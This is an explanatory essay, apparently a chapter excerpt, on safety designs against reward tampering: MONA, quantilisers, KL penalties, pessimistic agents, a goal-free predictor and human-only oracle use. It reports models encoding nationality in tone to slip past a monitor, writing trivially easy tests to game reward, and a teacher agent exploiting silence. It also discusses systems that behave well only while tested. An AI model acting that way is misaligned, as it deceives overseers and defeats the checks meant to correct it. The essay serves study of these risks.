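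Two other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. In one, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost nothing to penalise. Under MONA, nationality did not affect the decisions.

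In the other experiment, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward, but its programs did better on tests the researchers had kept back.

#### What an oracle could add

The approval must not depend on what actually happens. When the researchers let a frozen model complete each loan decision and used the result as approval, the trained model went back to hiding nationality in its tone. A trainer who waited for the magic box's next reading before approving an action would likewise bring back ordinary reinforcement learning. A meter is therefore of little use in MONA. An evaluator is more suitable because the overseer can predict where an action leads, submit that prediction and use the score as approval. The evaluator would judge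 the predicted outcome by perfect values, but the prediction would still be limited by the overseer's foresight.

MONA's reliance on an overseer's approval also makes the agent less capable. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such moves are good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. The magic box's measure is perfect too, but an agent in the world can interfere with the camera, whereas a Go player can't change the scoring system by placing stones. MONA would remove the agent's incentive to plan interference with the camera over many steps, but it would also rule out every brilliant river scheme that no overseer understands.

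The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, which they think people can still monitor. They also note that MONA only removes an incentive that comes from training, so a system that had come to want to deceive people for some other reason could still do so.

### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

A designer can also leave the agent's horizon alone and limit how hard the agent searches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) describes one such design, the researcher Jessica Taylor's quantiliser. It starts from a trusted distribution, such as the actions a person might take and how likely each one is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from, say, the top 1 per cent.

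Choosing from the top 1 per cent makes any given action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. The expected harm, of whatever kind, can therefore be at most 100 times as high.

Suppose the quantiliser ranks actions by the reading it predicts from the camera. One in 1,000 of the actions a person might take would leave the camera covered with a 1 and lose the whole value of the world, a loss we set at 1. All other predictions are correct. The average error under the trusted distribution is then 0.001, so the expected error for the top 1 per cent is at most 100 times that, or 0.1. It is exactly 0.1 here because the actions that cover the camera all rank at the top and make up a tenth of the group.

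| How the action is chosen | Chance of covering the camera |
|---|---|
| As a person would choose | 0.1% |
| At random from the top 10 per cent | 1% |
| At random from the top 1 per cent | 10% |
| The highest predicted reading | 100% |

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are dangerous, only that a person would rarely take them. Taylor also showed that quantilising is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm within this kind of limit. But a 10 per cent chance of losing everything is still terrible. Lowering it to 0.01 per cent with the same selection would require a trusted distribution in which only one action in a million covers the camera.

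The bound also covers only one decision at a time. If the agent makes 100 independent choices with a 10 per cent risk each time, the chance that it never covers the camera is about 0.003 per cent, compared with about 90 per cent for a person. Treating all 100 choices as one large action doesn't help. The person's risk for that action is about 10 per cent, and the bound allows the agent 100 times as much, which is over 100 per cent and so doesn't limit the agent's risk at all.

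*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions in worlds with finitely many states, and gives an efficient algorithm. It assumes that harms at different steps are independent. The stand and the paper violate this assumption, because neither does harm without the other.

A quantiliser gives up plans that people would practically never try. If nobody would think of a cure, its probability under the trusted distribution is close to zero, and multiplying that probability by 100 still leaves it close to zero. Given correct forecasts, a perfect evaluator could rank the available actions correctly, but it couldn't add the missing cure to them.

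### Staying close to what a person would do

Developers of language models use a related restraint. They first train a model to predict human writing, then use reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving too far from that model. They usually measure the distance with the KL divergence, which averages, over the new model's behaviour, the logarithm of how much more likely that behaviour has become. A new model that always does something the original would do once in 1,024 times has a KL divergence of 10 bits.

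If the original model were an exact copy of a trusted person, this would be strong protection, because an action the person would never take would carry an infinite penalty. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how the protection weakens when the model is only an imitation learned from examples. Suppose the person would never cover the camera, but the examples don't rule it out, so the imitation assigns it a probability of 1 per cent. An agent that covers the camera 1 per cent of the time matches the imitation exactly and incurs no penalty.

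The theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives simpler ones more weight. For any event that has never happened before, such as a flood on a leap day, one explanation is that people behave as they always have until the event and afterwards do whatever maximises reward. No past behaviour contradicts this, so the imitator has to give it some probability. The agent can then wait for the flood and start maximising reward, as that explanation predicts a person would.

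The penalty for making the switch depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the event and the reward rule. If the description takes 20 bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability of roughly one in a million, and a penalty limit of 20 bits is enough to let the agent make it with certainty. The theorem holds however well the people being imitated behaved. More examples of their behaviour help only by including more of the simple events, and as examples are added, the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows extraordinarily slowly.

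Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and its reward depended on how positive a classifier rated the student's replies. They limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 over the whole conversation, measured with natural logarithms. With a limit of 10, the agent could always do something that the original model would do in only about one in 22,000 conversations.

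The agents learned to say nothing. The student usually responded with silence, which the classifier scored as a neutral 0.5, and short exchanges left room for more of them. The agents used much of their budget for diverging from the original model to start this pattern, because once it had begun, the original model assigned a high probability to its continuing. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Another model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the trained agents' 85 to 89 per cent of the time.

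The reward was a poor measure of teaching, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do with a perfect signal. But the restraint was meant to keep the agent close to human behaviour, and it failed. An agent with the magic box would need the same restraint to stop it from tampering with the camera.

The proposed repair is to regularise the agent towards a more cautious imitation of a person. This imitation gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. If even one of these models rules out covering the camera, the agent can't cover it. When the models disagree too much to allow any action, the agent asks a person. With high probability, this restrains the agent at least as tightly as the person's actual policy would. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitation. Cohen and colleagues also accept that holding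 an agent to what people might do could limit how far it surpasses them.

### Assuming the worst about anything new

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same caution to the agent's beliefs about the world. The agent collects its models of the world, starting with the most probable, until they cover a chosen share of its belief, such as 95 per cent. It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, then picks the plan with the highest score. If every action might earn no reward, or a mentor seems likely to do much better, the agent lets the mentor act.

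A reward maximiser with a long horizon may hold the paper in front of the camera even if it is almost sure this will achieve nothing. The pessimistic agent can be deterred by a model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the agent covers the camera, and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The agent has never covered the camera, so none of its observations count against this model. If the model is among those the agent consults, holding up the paper has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent does something else.

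The same argument works for any event that a suitable model can detect, so the designers don't have to list what they fear. For each such event, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where β is the share of belief the agent consults, *w* is the initial probability of the true model, and *c* is the weight of the model with the zero rewards relative to the true one. Suppose *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001. With β at 95 per cent, the formula gives 5,000, which is no limit at all. To bring the probability down to 1 per cent, β has to be 99.99999 per cent.

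An agent this pessimistic would also avoid being the first to do many good things. Curing a disease for the first time is unprecedented, just as covering the camera for the first time is, so the agent may have to wait for its mentor to find the cure. It can still do better than its mentor, though. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and another worth 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. In general, like Mentee, it eventually does at least as well as its mentor.

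The mentor must also avoid covering the camera, even once as a demonstration, because covering it would then no longer be unprecedented. A sheet of paper that blows in front of the lens is less of a problem, because the agent still hasn't put one there itself. But an event in which the agent covers the lens takes longer to describe than one in which the lens is simply covered, so the agent needs to be more pessimistic to avoid it. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and their performance results don't establish how long it would take to match the mentor.

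### A predictor without goals

All these agents still pursue goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 paper that treats reward tampering as a failure of learning, Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors proposed a system that doesn't, called Scientist AI. One part forms theories to explain data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. People could use it for research, or to block another system's action if the estimated chance of harm is too high.

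Such a predictor would work well with an evaluator. People could ask the predictor what the river will be like in fifty years with and without the dam, then give both descriptions to the evaluator. The predictor would gain nothing from a high score, so it would have no motive to leave out the silt. Like the human simulator in the vault, it might still describe what people would believe instead of what would happen, because that error comes from training and doesn't require a goal.

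If the box were used only as a meter, people would have to use the predictor to forecast its readings. A predictor that has learned about the box through a camera may instead forecast what the camera will see, and it would correctly predict a 1 whenever a sheet of paper with a 1 on it blocks the view. Someone who ran the predictor on millions of plans and automatically carried out the one with the highest predicted reading would have rebuilt the reward maximiser. The arrangement is therefore safe only if people keep choosing the actions themselves, which makes it much slower than an agent.

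### Letting only people read the oracle

The builders could keep the oracle away from AI systems altogether. People would use its readings to choose among plans or systems, and no reading would enter any system's memory or reward. This would also be slow, since a person who checks one plan a minute gets through 480 in an eight-hour day.

A meter would let people try a plan, watch the reading and stop if it fell. This would improve on ordinary supervision, because a system can persuade its supervisors that the delta is healthy without changing the reading. This approach works best for large effects that appear quickly and that people can undo. The dam doesn't meet the last two conditions, because the harm appears after twenty years and nobody can restore the delta.

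Small effects would be hard to detect because the meter covers the whole world. If a plan raises the reading by 0.001 in a month, while everything else moves it up or down by about 0.01, people would need about 400 independent trials before the average effect was twice as large as the noise left after averaging.

With an evaluator, people could compare plans before carrying them out, and the noise wouldn't matter, but they would still need forecasts of what each plan would do. If the system that proposes a plan also forecasts its results, and is aiming to get that plan chosen, it has a reason to make the forecast too favorable. People can have other systems check the forecast, which helps as long as those systems don't share the first system's aim or mistakes.

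Choosing among systems is harder than choosing among plans. Suppose one candidate in 100 behaves well only while it believes people are testing it. It passes every test, while half of the ordinary candidates fail through lack of skill. About one in 50 of the systems that pass is then deceptive, double the share before testing. This happens even though the meter's rising reading is correct, because the world really does get better during the test.

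People can keep measuring how good the world is after they release a system. If the system starts behaving worse, the measure falls and they can switch it off. A system that predicts this has a reason to behave well until they can no longer do so. Longer tests don't solve the problem if the system can still detect that people are in control, but tests that it can't distinguish from real opportunities to act without being switched off might.

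The separation also weakens with use. Suppose people keep the best of 100 systems, make 100 variants of it, and repeat this ten times. No system has seen a reading, but the readings have determined which traits survived. If some variants learned to influence the people who read the box, or to do well only when tested, those traits could spread as they would in ordinary training. To avoid this, builders can use the oracle only for occasional checks, but then it helps them much less in finding better systems.
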